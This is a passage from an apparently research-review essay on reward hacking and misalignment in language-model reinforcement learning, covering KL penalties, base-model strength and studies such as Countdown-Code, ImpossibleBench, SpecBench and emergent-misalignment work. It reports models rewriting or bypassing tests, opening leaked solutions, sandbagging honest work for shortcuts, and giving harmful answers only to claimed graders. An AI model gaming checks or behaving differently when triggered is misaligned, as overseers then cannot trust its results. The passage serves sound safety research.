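The table shows the divergence for c = 10, first with a heavy tail and then with an exponential one, which counts as light.

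| Threshold t | Policy's chance of exceeding t | KL if h(t) = 1/t³ | KL if h(t) = exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | about 10 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | about 10 nats |

With the heavy tail, a policy can achieve the same average gain with almost no KL divergence by aiming for rarer and more extreme rewards, but with the exponential tail, aiming higher doesn't reduce the divergence needed. If the true value is sub-Gaussian, Mroueh's upper bound implies that a divergence of 0.0003 nats can improve it by at most about 0.02σ.

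Such a policy would be hard to recognize, because it copies the base nearly all the time. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, Kwa's forum post on the result, drew the objection that the policy would have to encounter some of the extreme rewards during training to learn from them, and that developers could easily catch them as outliers. Kwa accepted this and changed the post's description of detection from "impossible" to "difficult". Kwa still worried about future training methods that optimize better and may be opaque to people, for example by having an agent simulate situations internally.

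The theorem also doesn't show that training would find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think that, under a KL penalty, reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, and true value may then grow too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on divergence. They imagine a system that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it hacks the reward, and how extreme each hack is. Once average reward is high, making the hacks more extreme adds more reward than improving quality does, so the system gives up quality to stay within the cap.

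Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error has a light tail and is independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. They concede that independence probably fails in practice, and one of their examples shows how this can limit the gain. In it, true value follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy makes errors, with a standard deviation of 2, only on outputs within one standard deviation of average. The errors are light-tailed and average out to zero, but the highest scores go almost entirely to outputs in this middle range that the proxy overrates, so extreme selection raises true value by at most one standard deviation.

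Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens roughly followed a normal curve, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random tokens were less clear because they included one outlier that could suggest a heavy tail. The search for high-scoring strings also found nothing extreme, and together these results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart was not a problem for these models. But Kwa and colleagues could not search all possible texts, and they measured the tail of the total reward rather than of the error itself.

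The over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured therefore needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect it comes from dependence between error and true value, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails. They also conclude that the KL term alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

### Would a stronger base fatten the tail?

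Kwa and colleagues did not compare weaker and stronger bases, so any answer to this question is an inference. The tail is the tail of the scores given to the base model's outputs, so it depends on both the scorer and the base. Kwa expects heavy tails in open-ended tasks with real-world outcomes. Financial returns and wealth are heavy-tailed. Agents that exploit a flaw in a physics simulator can get values thousands of times larger than normal, and an agent rated on an unbounded scale might persuade the rater to write down an enormous number. Extreme scores in all these cases take skill, so a stronger base model would presumably reach them more often.

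But even if a stronger base model finds exploits more often, that may not change much under a KL limit. Suppose an exploit earns a reward of 1,000, and a policy uses it 1 percent of the time to raise its average reward by about 10. If the weak base finds the exploit once in a trillion draws, the policy is about 0.22 nats from that base. If the strong base finds it once in a million draws, the policy is about 0.08 nats from that base. The exploit is a million times more likely under the strong base, but both policies fit easily within any ordinary KL limit. The base model's strength matters little here because anchoring to even the weak base gave almost no protection.

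This comparison assumes that the optimizer has already found the exploit. In practice, a policy usually has to produce an exploit during training before the reward can reinforce it. In ten million draws, the strong base would produce it about ten times and the weak base almost certainly never. A stronger base may therefore make the exploit much easier to find, even if it hardly changes the KL divergence needed to use it.

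The scorer may matter more than either effect. If the reward always lies between 0 and 1, it has no heavy tail under any base model. Kwa also suggested in the post's comments that errors might stay smaller than true value if the reward model were as smart as the policy and continually received new data. Setting a maximum reward has a drawback, however. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses if developers clipped its rewards.

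### Developers often drop or move the anchor

The comparison between a weak and a strong base usually holds the budget fixed, but developers seldom do. *Lecture 10* of Lambert's 2026 course on training language models after pretraining describes how practice changed. The first work on training language models from human feedback set a target KL and adjusted the penalty coefficient β by up to 2 percent at each update to stay near it. Later developers mostly chose a small fixed penalty. Many who train reasoning models on automatically checkable answers now use none.

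*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open model, explains that the developers removed the KL term from reasoning training to speed up improvement. In the last stage, they trained the model to match its checkpoints from earlier stages so it would recover skills it had lost. This also pulls the model toward a reference, but one that has already gone through reward training.

*Tmax* (2026) describes a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. Lambert, who worked on it, reports that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered reward, so the final recipe omits the penalty. Instead, it ignores tokens where the model being trained has drifted too far from the copy that generated the training samples. This keeps individual updates reliable but doesn't limit how far the model can move from its pretrained starting point over many updates.

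Much of the work in *Tmax* went into the scorer. An AI judge found that 76 percent of the original tasks had checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and 11 percent leaked the answer. A 9-billion-parameter model scored 65.6 percent on a terminal benchmark after training on the repaired tasks, compared with 59.8 percent after training on the unrepaired ones. *Tmax* says the repairs probably helped by leaving fewer shortcuts to learn. This fits the view that the reward deserves more attention than the anchor, although the repair experiment did not vary the anchor.

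Other recipes keep the penalty. *GUI-Libra* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, found that a KL penalty made training more stable and offline tests better predictors of success in live use. The correlation between offline scores and live success was 0.76 across all models tested, but 0.63 among those trained without the penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) keeps a KL term but uses a moving average of the policy as the reference, so the anchor follows the model as it changes. A more abrupt version periodically replaces the reference with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that such resets helped keep the reward model accurate. It also warns that dropping the penalty risks reward hacking when a learned reward model or an AI judge sets the reward.

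Sources disagree even about some open models. UK AISI lists DeepSeek and Kimi among the developers that use a KL penalty or something nearly equivalent, while Lambert reports that the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. The two sources may be counting different things as a penalty. UK AISI notes that closed laboratories have not published the training details of their current models, although early published work included a KL penalty. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a new closed model was trained with a tighter or looser KL budget than the one before it, or with any at all.

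Lambert cites research showing that even without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model, because the model learns from its own samples. But this tendency does not limit how far the model can move, and it gives no guarantee about rare harm.

### What a limit can still do

A weak penalty can still affect how often a model misbehaves. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies a simplified model in which training shifts probability among fixed sets of good and bad answers. Let ℓ be the log odds of a bad answer under the policy and ℓ_ref the same quantity under the reference. A penalty on the split between good and bad answers changes ℓ at the rate

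−β · (ℓ − ℓ_ref),

so it always pulls the share of bad answers back toward the reference's share.

The paper does not assume this, but if a flawed reward pushes ℓ upward at a constant rate g, the log odds settle at ℓ_ref + g/β. If g/β is 5, training multiplies the odds of a bad answer by about 150. A base that gives bad answers 0.01 percent of the time then becomes a policy that gives them 1.5 percent of the time, while a base at 0.1 percent rises to 13 percent. If g/β is 15, both policies give bad answers more than 99 percent of the time. The anchor therefore makes little difference when the penalty is very weak compared with the reward for bad answers, but it can make a large difference when the two are closer.

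A quantilizer's cap on each probability ratio helps a great deal in the heavy-tailed example, where the base exceeds a reward of 1,000 once in a billion draws. A 0.01-quantilizer can exceed 1,000 at most once in ten million draws, which adds less than 0.001 to its average reward. The policy with 0.15 nats of KL exceeded it once in a hundred draws, which added at least 10. Kwa's post notes that capping these ratios still gives some true benefit when errors have heavy tails. But the cap is relative to the base, so the choice of base still matters a lot for quantilizers and best-of-N.

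Even this protection depends on a moderate q. Kwa and colleagues also studied an optimizer that accepts only outputs scoring above a threshold, which is how a quantilizer selects. They prove that if the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the accepted outputs falls back to the base model's average as the threshold rises. A developer who keeps shrinking q therefore raises the ceiling on harm and, under those conditions, eventually gets no more true value than from plain imitation.

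## Whether the contents of the base model decide what optimization reaches

Suppose two models differ only in how often they attempt to cheat, and a developer trains both on the same flawed reward. If the starting distribution has little effect on the outcome, both should end up cheating about equally often. If optimization mainly amplifies what a model already does, a small initial difference should become a large one.

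### About 190 hacks in a training set

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a task in which cheating can be measured exactly. The task uses the arithmetic game Countdown, where a player combines given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model receives two Python files. One holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other holds a test that checks the answer. The model returns edited versions of both.

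The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward, which is not used in training, is 1 only if the answer reaches the original target with the original numbers. An answer that earns the proxy reward but not the true one counts as a hack. For example, one model had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. After three sums failed to reach 57, it changed the target to 175, the result of the last sum. Another model given the same puzzle rewrote the test so that it always passed.

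Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, directly on the proxy reward. All eight could edit the test and were told in the prompt they would be rewarded only if it passed. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack, while the other six got better at the arithmetic.

Khalifa and colleagues next fine-tuned the model on answers from a stronger one, as many developers do before reinforcement learning. They collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution, and the filter could not remove those answers because a successful hack passes the test. About 1.2 percent of the remaining answers, or roughly 190, were hacks.

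They fine-tuned the models that had not learned to hack on these answers, then repeated the reinforcement learning. The models still almost never hacked when the second round of reinforcement learning began. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B then reached peak hacking rates of 80 to 90 percent during training, and hacked more than 96 percent of the time in the final evaluation. But Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

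A control run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct makes it fairly clear that, for this model, hacks in the fine-tuning data caused the later hacking. When Khalifa and colleagues removed those hacks (about 190 answers) and changed nothing else, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78 percent of the arithmetic puzzles honestly.

Khalifa and colleagues list no KL coefficient among their training settings and do not state whether they used a KL penalty, so their study tests the starting distribution and not a KL cap. They describe the measured hacking rate after fine-tuning only as "nearly zero", so calculating what a cap would have allowed requires assuming a rate. If a model hacks in 1.2 percent of its draws, a policy that always hacks is ln(1/0.012), or about 4.4 nats, away from it. If the model hacks once in 100,000 draws, the distance is 11.5 nats.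 A cap of 4.6 nats would therefore permit constant hacking in the first case but not in the second.

The starting rate also affects whether training finds the hack. Each step used 256 answers, eight for each of 32 problems. At a rate of 1.2 percent, about three answers per step would be hacks. At one in 100,000, a hack would appear about once every 390 steps, which is most of a training run.

To find out how much the share of hacks matters, Khalifa and colleagues replaced some honest answers with hacks in sets of 2,000 answers, then fine-tuned three small models on those sets. The table shows roughly where the hacking rates settled after reinforcement learning.

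| Model | 5% hacks in the data | 10% or 20% hacks in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

In all three models, hacking started later with the smallest share. The share also affected the final rate in the two Qwen models, but in Llama-3.2-3B it affected only the speed. So the starting distribution can have a large effect up to some point and very little beyond it.

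Raising the share of hacks from 5 to 20 percent also raises their number from 100 to 400, so this test cannot separate the effects of share and number. A comparison across the experiments suggests that the share matters rather than the number. Llama-3.2-3B ended below 20 percent after fine-tuning on roughly 190 hacks among 15,599 answers, but reached about 80 percent after fine-tuning on only 100 hacks among 2,000 answers. The total amount of fine-tuning also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

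The data also influenced which hack the models learned. After fine-tuning on o4-mini's answers, nearly every hack by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replaced the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack from reward alone, always changed the target. But cheating also increased on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. An AI monitor judged 3 percent of the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing answers to be cheating, and 38 percent after both stages of training. The trained model mostly cheated by copying expected outputs into its code, which it had not learned to do on the Countdown task.

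In the two models that learned to hack from reward alone, hacking rose sharply as honest performance stopped improving. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, honest performance fell as hacking rose, so hacking replaced honest solutions that these models could already produce. A strong base model's ability to do the task honestly may therefore protect less against hacking than one would hope.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a similar difference between two models trained to write science answers, which an AI judge scored against a list of criteria. One model began by imitating answers that a teacher model had written to satisfy the criteria. The other began with on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher's feedback on them. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, 75.2 percent of the first model's answers contained phrases that referred to the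 criteria or praised the answer, compared with 1.7 percent of the second's. When the judge regraded the answers with instructions to ignore such claims, the first model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's barely changed. The two starting points differed in training method as well as content, so this is weaker evidence than the control run with Countdown.

### What a model reads about AI

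Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, looked for the source of a model's inclinations in its pretraining text. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and a second on similar text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. One of these two models was given documents depicting AIs that behave badly when the stakes are high, and the other was given documents depicting AIs that behave well.

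The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios from articles but not those from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any further training.

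| Pretraining text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

Picking at random would score 50 percent, so the documents about misaligned AIs moved the model from slightly better than chance to chance. They had no effect on the scenarios they did not cover. The documents about aligned AIs had a large effect on both sets of scenarios. This is good evidence that pretraining text can make a model less inclined to misbehave, but much weaker evidence that it can make a model more inclined to.

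All four models then went through the same further training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34 percent of the time, and the model trained on text about aligned AIs chose it 9 percent of the time. The ordinary model's odds of choosing the misaligned option were about 8.3 times the other model's before this training and about 5.2 times afterwards. Ideal KL-anchored training with the same reward and penalty would have kept that ratio constant. Most of the advantage survived, but the comparison is loose because the real training was mostly imitation of example conversations and the prompts differed.

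The model pretrained on extra text about misaligned AIs began slightly worse than the ordinary model but ended up better after later training. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train away from it. If so, the amount of harmful text in the pretraining data can be a poor guide to how the finished model behaves. Timing also mattered, because documents about misaligned AIs added near the end of pretraining increased misalignment, and the increase lasted through later training.

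Good documents also worked well when added only in the last 1 percent of pretraining. Without the special prompt, the finished model then chose misalignment 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent when the documents had been there from the start. A developer could therefore try this on an existing base model, with an average loss of about two percentage points across seven capability tests.

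These numbers measure which of two described actions a model picks, not whether it would carry that action out. Tice and colleagues chose this kind of test because their models were too weak for realistic tasks. They also used no reinforcement learning, so the experiment did not test whether the better inclination would last if the models were rewarded for misbehaving. The fall from 45 to 9 percent is fivefold. Even if real attempts at harm fell by as much, under the break-even condition that would offset only a fivefold rise in competence, not the sixtyfold rise in the worked example.

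### A good character under a bad reward

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether good inclinations withstand such a reward. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution. Its rules included never gaming an evaluation and never helping anyone cause serious harm. The model learned from synthetic documents about the rules, then from example answers that followed them, and finally from an AI judge that rewarded following them. They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking the rules.

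One kind of training used coding environments with exploitable tests. Hacking was then measured on held-out tasks from ImpossibleBench, whose altered tests no correct program can pass. On the benchmark's shorter problems, the original gpt-oss-20b's hacking rate rose from 3 to 38 percent. Two versions with character training had rarely hacked before, but afterwards they hacked 52 and 13 percent of the time. These two versions had learned different reasons for the same rules, but repeated runs varied so much that the gap between 52 and 13 percent is weak evidence that the reasons made a difference.

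A control showed that most of the change came from the exploitable reward. When the same two versions were trained on ordinary bug-fixing tasks with protected tests, they hacked only 0.5 and 6.4 percent of the time. Character training had also been less complete than the low starting rates suggest. On ImpossibleBench's larger repository tasks, the character-trained models hacked about as often as the original even before they were trained on the exploitable reward.

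The second kind of training rewarded answers to harmful requests when the requests were rewritten as mathematics problems. The original model gave harmful answers to 8 percent of such requests at the start and 92 percent after 120 steps. The character-trained models started at 1.4 percent or less and learned more slowly. After 60 steps they had reached about 60 percent, compared with 82 percent for the original, but by step 120 they were at 85 to 91 percent.

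The original model's odds of a harmful answer rose about 130-fold. Under ideal KL-anchored training with the same reward, the same factor would take a model from 1.4 percent harmful answers to about 65 percent. The character-trained models ended up well above that, so they lost more of their head start than they would have under such training. Khursheed and colleagues describe no KL penalty, so their experiment shows what a bad reward does to a good starting point when nothing explicitly holds the model near it, and leaves open whether a good anchor would work if the developer enforced the budget.

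In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded a model for harmful answers only when the request came after a paragraph in which the user claimed to be one of the model's graders. Before training, the model gave no harmful answers to 313 test requests, with or without the paragraph. After 150 training steps, it gave harmful answers to 96 percent of the requests with the paragraph and to fewer than 1 percent of those without it.

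A low starting rate was clearly not much of a barrier here. The reward probably helped. The judge scored how completely and usefully each answer met the request, so a slightly less evasive refusal could score slightly higher than a flat one. This fits Clay and colleagues' finding about partial credit. The Countdown reward was nearly all-or-nothing, which may be part of why six of the eight models there never found the hack.

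Parts of the taught character survived. After the hacking reward, the character-trained models still gamed the scoring about half as often as the original on a set of mostly written tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by how many grateful phrases it contains. The constitution's arbitrary preference for certain cheeses mostly survived both kinds of training, although a preference for American companies often eroded. Good inclinations held up best on tasks unlike the ones that rewarded bad behaviour.

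The character also affected the models' reasoning. Before 92 percent of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did so before 34 percent of its harmful answers. The character-trained models still remembered the rules, but the rules no longer prevented the behaviour.

Rewarding good conduct at the same time helped only a little. When the judge that enforced the constitution scored answers to the other prompts in the second experiment, the share of harmful answers rose more slowly but still reached about 65 percent by step 120. In the coding experiment, mixing in questions about the constitution did not reduce hacking on ImpossibleBench.

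### How little training it takes

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming answers with hidden security flaws, and the models began to give harmful replies to unrelated everyday questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. If a few thousand narrow examples can change a model's replies this broadly, they probably didn't teach it every harmful opinion it then expresses. A more natural reading is that the model could already write such replies, and safety training had only made them rare.

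Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, measured emergent misalignment with and without a KL penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a safety-trained chat model, on 5,400 subtly harmful answers from one field at a time. The penalty pulled the model being fine-tuned back toward the original chat model, which gave misaligned answers to general questions 0.08 percent of the time.

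| Field of the harmful answers | Misaligned on general questions: no penalty | With KL penalty | Misaligned in the trained field: no penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Law | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medicine | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed more than 90 percent of the broad misalignment in every field, and between about a third and two thirds of the narrow misalignment, even though it measured divergence only on the fine-tuning examples, not on the general questions. This is evidence against the view that the anchor has little effect on what optimization reaches. However, each figure comes from a single run, and the model was trained to imitate fixed answers, not to search for reward.

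Kaczér and colleagues give the weight of the penalty but not the resulting KL divergence, so only a minimum can be calculated, using the grouping formula from the worked example. Raising the share of misaligned answers from 0.08 to 25.3 percent requires a KL divergence of at least 1.2 nats per answer, averaged over the general questions. With the penalty, the share rose only to 2.2 percent, which requires at least 0.05 nats. The actual divergences were surely larger, because fine-tuning changes style as well as content. Still, the minimum of 1.2 nats is well below a budget of 4.6 nats, so such a budget would not by itself rule out a broadly harmful manner.

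The penalty also blocked some harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues invented an algebra task in which symbols swap meanings, so a plus sign might mean division. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on the three versions with swapped symbols from about 0 to between 30 and 38 percent, but with the penalty it stayed at 0 or 1 percent. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. How much the penalty interferes with learning seems to depend on how far a task is from what the model already does.

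Researchers dispute how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it very sensitive to small features of the data. Answer length largely explained why a few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. With lengths equalized, the models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned. Khursheed and colleagues found that flagrant emergent misalignment stayed at or below 0.5 percent after all their training, including the training that taught hacking, so learning to cheat on code does not always make a model broadly malicious.

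Changing a model's training documents has not prevented the effect in attempts so far. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The aim was that if the model later learned to hack, it would not infer that it was bad in general. It still became broadly misaligned once reinforcement learning taught it to hack. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about aligned AIs did not protect against emergent misalignment either.

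### Inclination without a test of capability

The Countdown control and the pretraining experiment changed a model's inclinations without changing its size or most of its training. Together they give good reason to think that a modest change in the starting distribution can have a large effect later. The character-training study gives equally good reason not to rely on a low starting rate of misbehaviour when the reward favours it and nothing enforces a budget. A developer who switches to a stronger base model therefore needs to know whether its inclinations differ from the old model's, and cannot assume that a low rate of misbehaviour will stay low during training.

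None of these experiments varied the capability of the base model alone. Tice and colleagues used one size of model, and Khursheed and colleagues used one model. Khalifa and colleagues compared sizes, but they also varied the method, training only a small set of added weights in the larger models and all the weights in the smaller ones. Their results on size were also inconsistent. After the same contaminated fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B hacked more than 96 percent of the time and Qwen3-4B less than 20 percent, as one would expect if stronger models were more dangerous. But the 8-billion-parameter Llama model hacked less than the 3-billion-parameter one, and without the fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to hack while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not.

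The Countdown hack also takes almost no skill, since making a test always pass requires one line of code and nearly any model that attempts it will succeed. The experiment therefore provides substantial evidence about models' inclination to hack but almost none about their competence, which a stronger base model is supposed to raise. It is similarly unclear how emergent misalignment relates to model size. Betley and colleagues found it most reliably in the large model GPT-4o and much less in models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, but later work produced it consistently in models as small as half a billion.

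A direct test would take base models that differ in strength but are equally inclined to hack, give them a task where hacking requires skill, and train them with the same KL budget. Existing experiments cover parts of this test. *SimHack* (2026), for example, records training runs with several strengths of KL penalty on 992 programming problems where the model can overwrite the tests. Matching the models' inclinations beforehand would probably be the hardest part, because a stronger model usually differs from a weaker one in training data as well as skill.

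## Whether more capable models cheat more or less

A stronger base model is no more dangerous than a weaker one if its inclination to cheat falls at least as fast as its competence at cheating rises. Several research groups have measured how often models of different strengths cheat on programming tasks. Results from two of their benchmarks seem to conflict, because more capable models generally cheat more on one, while on the other they cheat less.

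### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes existing programming tasks and changes the tests to contradict the instructions. A task might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. "One-off" tasks change one expected result, and "conflicting" tasks add a second test that contradicts an existing one. The prompt tells the model to follow the written specification, to stop and report flawed tests, and not to edit them. A program that passes must have violated the specification, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. Zhong and colleagues measured capability by each model's score on the original tasks.

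On tasks from SWE-bench, which draws on real software projects, models with higher original scores generally cheated more. GPT-5, the strongest of the eight models, cheated on 54 percent of the conflicting tasks and 76 percent of the one-off tasks. But among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Like harmful mass, the cheating rate depends on both inclination and competence, because failed attempts don't count. Some of the methods took skill, such as building values that compare as equal to anything, or recording how often a test had called a function so that it could return a different answer to the same question the second time. A weaker model that tried these methods and failed would not be counted as cheating, so the rate could rise with competence even if the inclination to cheat stayed the same.

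A strict prompt also cut GPT-5's cheating on conflicting tasks from 92 to 1 percent on shorter problems from LiveCodeBench. On the SWE-bench tasks, a similar change lowered it only from 66 to 54 percent. Adding an option to hand the task back to a human then lowered it to 9 percent, though this helped much less with Opus 4.1. Much of GPT-5's cheating may therefore have come from having no honest way to finish.

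### Tasks with an honest solution

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set 30 larger tasks, from a program that reads JSON files (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). Each task comes with a reference program that passes every test, so an honest solution exists. The agent sees tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests then combine the features in ways the specification already requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might do both in one query. The reward hacking gap is

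gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests.

Almost every model scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, did better on the hidden tests and so had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores. No model eliminated the gap. The gap also grew with the size of the task, and its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program.

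Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but an agent can produce the same gap without trying to cheat if it builds every feature correctly but fails to make them work together. Some agents clearly did game the tests, including one that wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized test inputs. But weaker models may have had larger gaps mostly because they are worse at building large programs. SpecBench is therefore better evidence that stronger models make fewer accidental errors than that they try to cheat less often.

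### A stronger starting model in reward training

Neither benchmark trains models on the flawed score. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) did train a model on a flawed score, to write fast programs for graphics chips. A correct program earned 0.3 plus its speed relative to a reference version written in PyTorch, a standard software library. An incorrect program earned nothing. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often hacked this reward by copying the reference version it was supposed to replace, which was one reason they changed the starting model.

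Baronio and colleagues explain that when a model can't write correct programs, hacks are probably the only answers that earn anything. Their training method then reinforces those hacks disproportionately. It samples 16 answers to each task, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If a share p of the answers earn the same reward and the rest earn nothing, each rewarded answer gets a weight of

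√((1−p)/p).

A single hack among 15 failures gets a weight of about 3.9. If seven of those failures were instead honest answers that got the same reward as the hack, the hack's weight would fall to 1, and training would reinforce the honest answers equally. Training therefore reinforces each hack less when the model can also do the task honestly.

The team switched to QwQ-32B, a more capable model, "as a stronger prior", but hacking continued in a subtler form. On tasks that combine several operations, the model rewrote the simple ones and left the one that needed the most compute, such as a convolution, in PyTorch. The team then gave no reward to any answer that used PyTorch's ready-made functions.

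The reward formula suggests one reason why a stronger model might still hack. Even if it can write a correct program honestly, it may get more reward by copying the reference version. A copy runs at about the same speed as the reference, so it earns about 1.3 if the checks miss it. An honest, correct program that runs half as fast earns only 0.8.

Baronio and colleagues do not report hacking rates for the two models, which also differed in more than size. In their first training runs, they set the KL coefficient to zero so that the model could move freely from its starting point. Kevin therefore shows what can happen when developers change the starting model, but it does not test changing the anchor under the same KL budget.

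### When honesty pays

One explanation fits all three results. The effect of a stronger model depends on whether honest successes grow faster than successful cheats, as in the earlier comparison of sound and harmful programs. Honest success is impossible on ImpossibleBench, so every passing answer is a cheat and a model that is better at cheating looks worse. On tasks that can be done honestly, a stronger model succeeds honestly more often, and cheats can become a smaller share of the passing answers. On this account, a stronger base is safer on tasks it can do honestly and riskier on tasks it can pass only by cheating. A task can move from the second group to the first as models improve, as some of Kevin's tasks did, but developers then tend to set harder tasks.

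Results from the second half of 2026 support the part about difficulty. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, placed a folder with the reference solution and the test files inside 89 ordinary terminal tasks, along with a note saying what the files were for. Software recorded whenever an agent opened the files. With no warning about cheating, five recent models opened them in 23 to 48 percent of runs. In runs with a general warning, models opened them more often on tasks that took models longer to solve. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found the same pattern in difficult repairs to large open-source projects. Models usually began honestly and started looking for a leaked solution when they got stuck.

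These studies compare easy tasks with hard ones more than they compare weak models with strong ones. Roth and colleagues also ran four of their models on ImpossibleBench, where they cheated on 78 to 100 percent of the tasks, compared with 54 percent for GPT-5 on the conflicting tasks a year earlier. This might mean that newer models cheat more when they can't succeed honestly, but differences in prompts could also explain it, since prompts greatly affected how often GPT-5 cheated. On EvilGenie, another reward hacking benchmark, the same four models cheated at most 2 percent of the time. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four on the terminal tasks and least often on ImpossibleBench, so we can't tell from one benchmark which model is more inclined to cheat.

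How often agents cheat can depend more on the type of task than on the model. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), no agent hacked on the mathematics contest AIME 2025, while a check flagged most runs on BFCL, a benchmark for calling software tools. Claude Fable 5 used the widest range of hacks, which suggests that a capable model may have more ways to cheat when a task can be exploited.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, got a result that the simple explanation does not predict. They asked seven agents to build prediction models on three synthetic datasets. In the first dataset, each number to predict was the sum of three parts:

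(part that depends on the features) + (fixed offset for each entity) + noise.

An entity might be a user or a device. An honest model can learn the first part. But the same entities appeared in the training and public test data, so an agent could also recover an entity's offset by looking up its average. This improved the public score but failed on hidden data with new entities. The second dataset offered a similar shortcut through near-duplicate rows. In the third, the labels were random, so no honest model could do better than 50 percent.

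The judges found reward hacking in 82.5 percent of runs on the first dataset, 72.5 percent on the second and only 16.3 percent on the third, the coin flips. If agents cheated mainly when they had no honest route, the coin flips should have had the highest rate. Part of the difference arises because agents often read the coin-flip test labels, but the judges counted this as hacking only if the final solution relied on them. Half of the prompts contained no rule against looking up entities, so some of the "hacks" in the first dataset may have been reasonable attempts to get the score the agent had been asked for. However, a rule against such shortcuts reduced hacking across all three datasets only from 60 to 54 percent.

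The better explanation is that an honest route protects against hacking only if it scores about as well as the shortcut. In the first two datasets the shortcut always scored higher, as successful deceptions did in the original worked example. Capability made little consistent difference. Claude Opus 4.6 hacked somewhat more than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 (76 against 69 percent), while Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked slightly less than Gemini 3 Flash (62 against 65 percent). Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that the size of the policy made little difference to over-optimization.

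### Measuring the two factors separately

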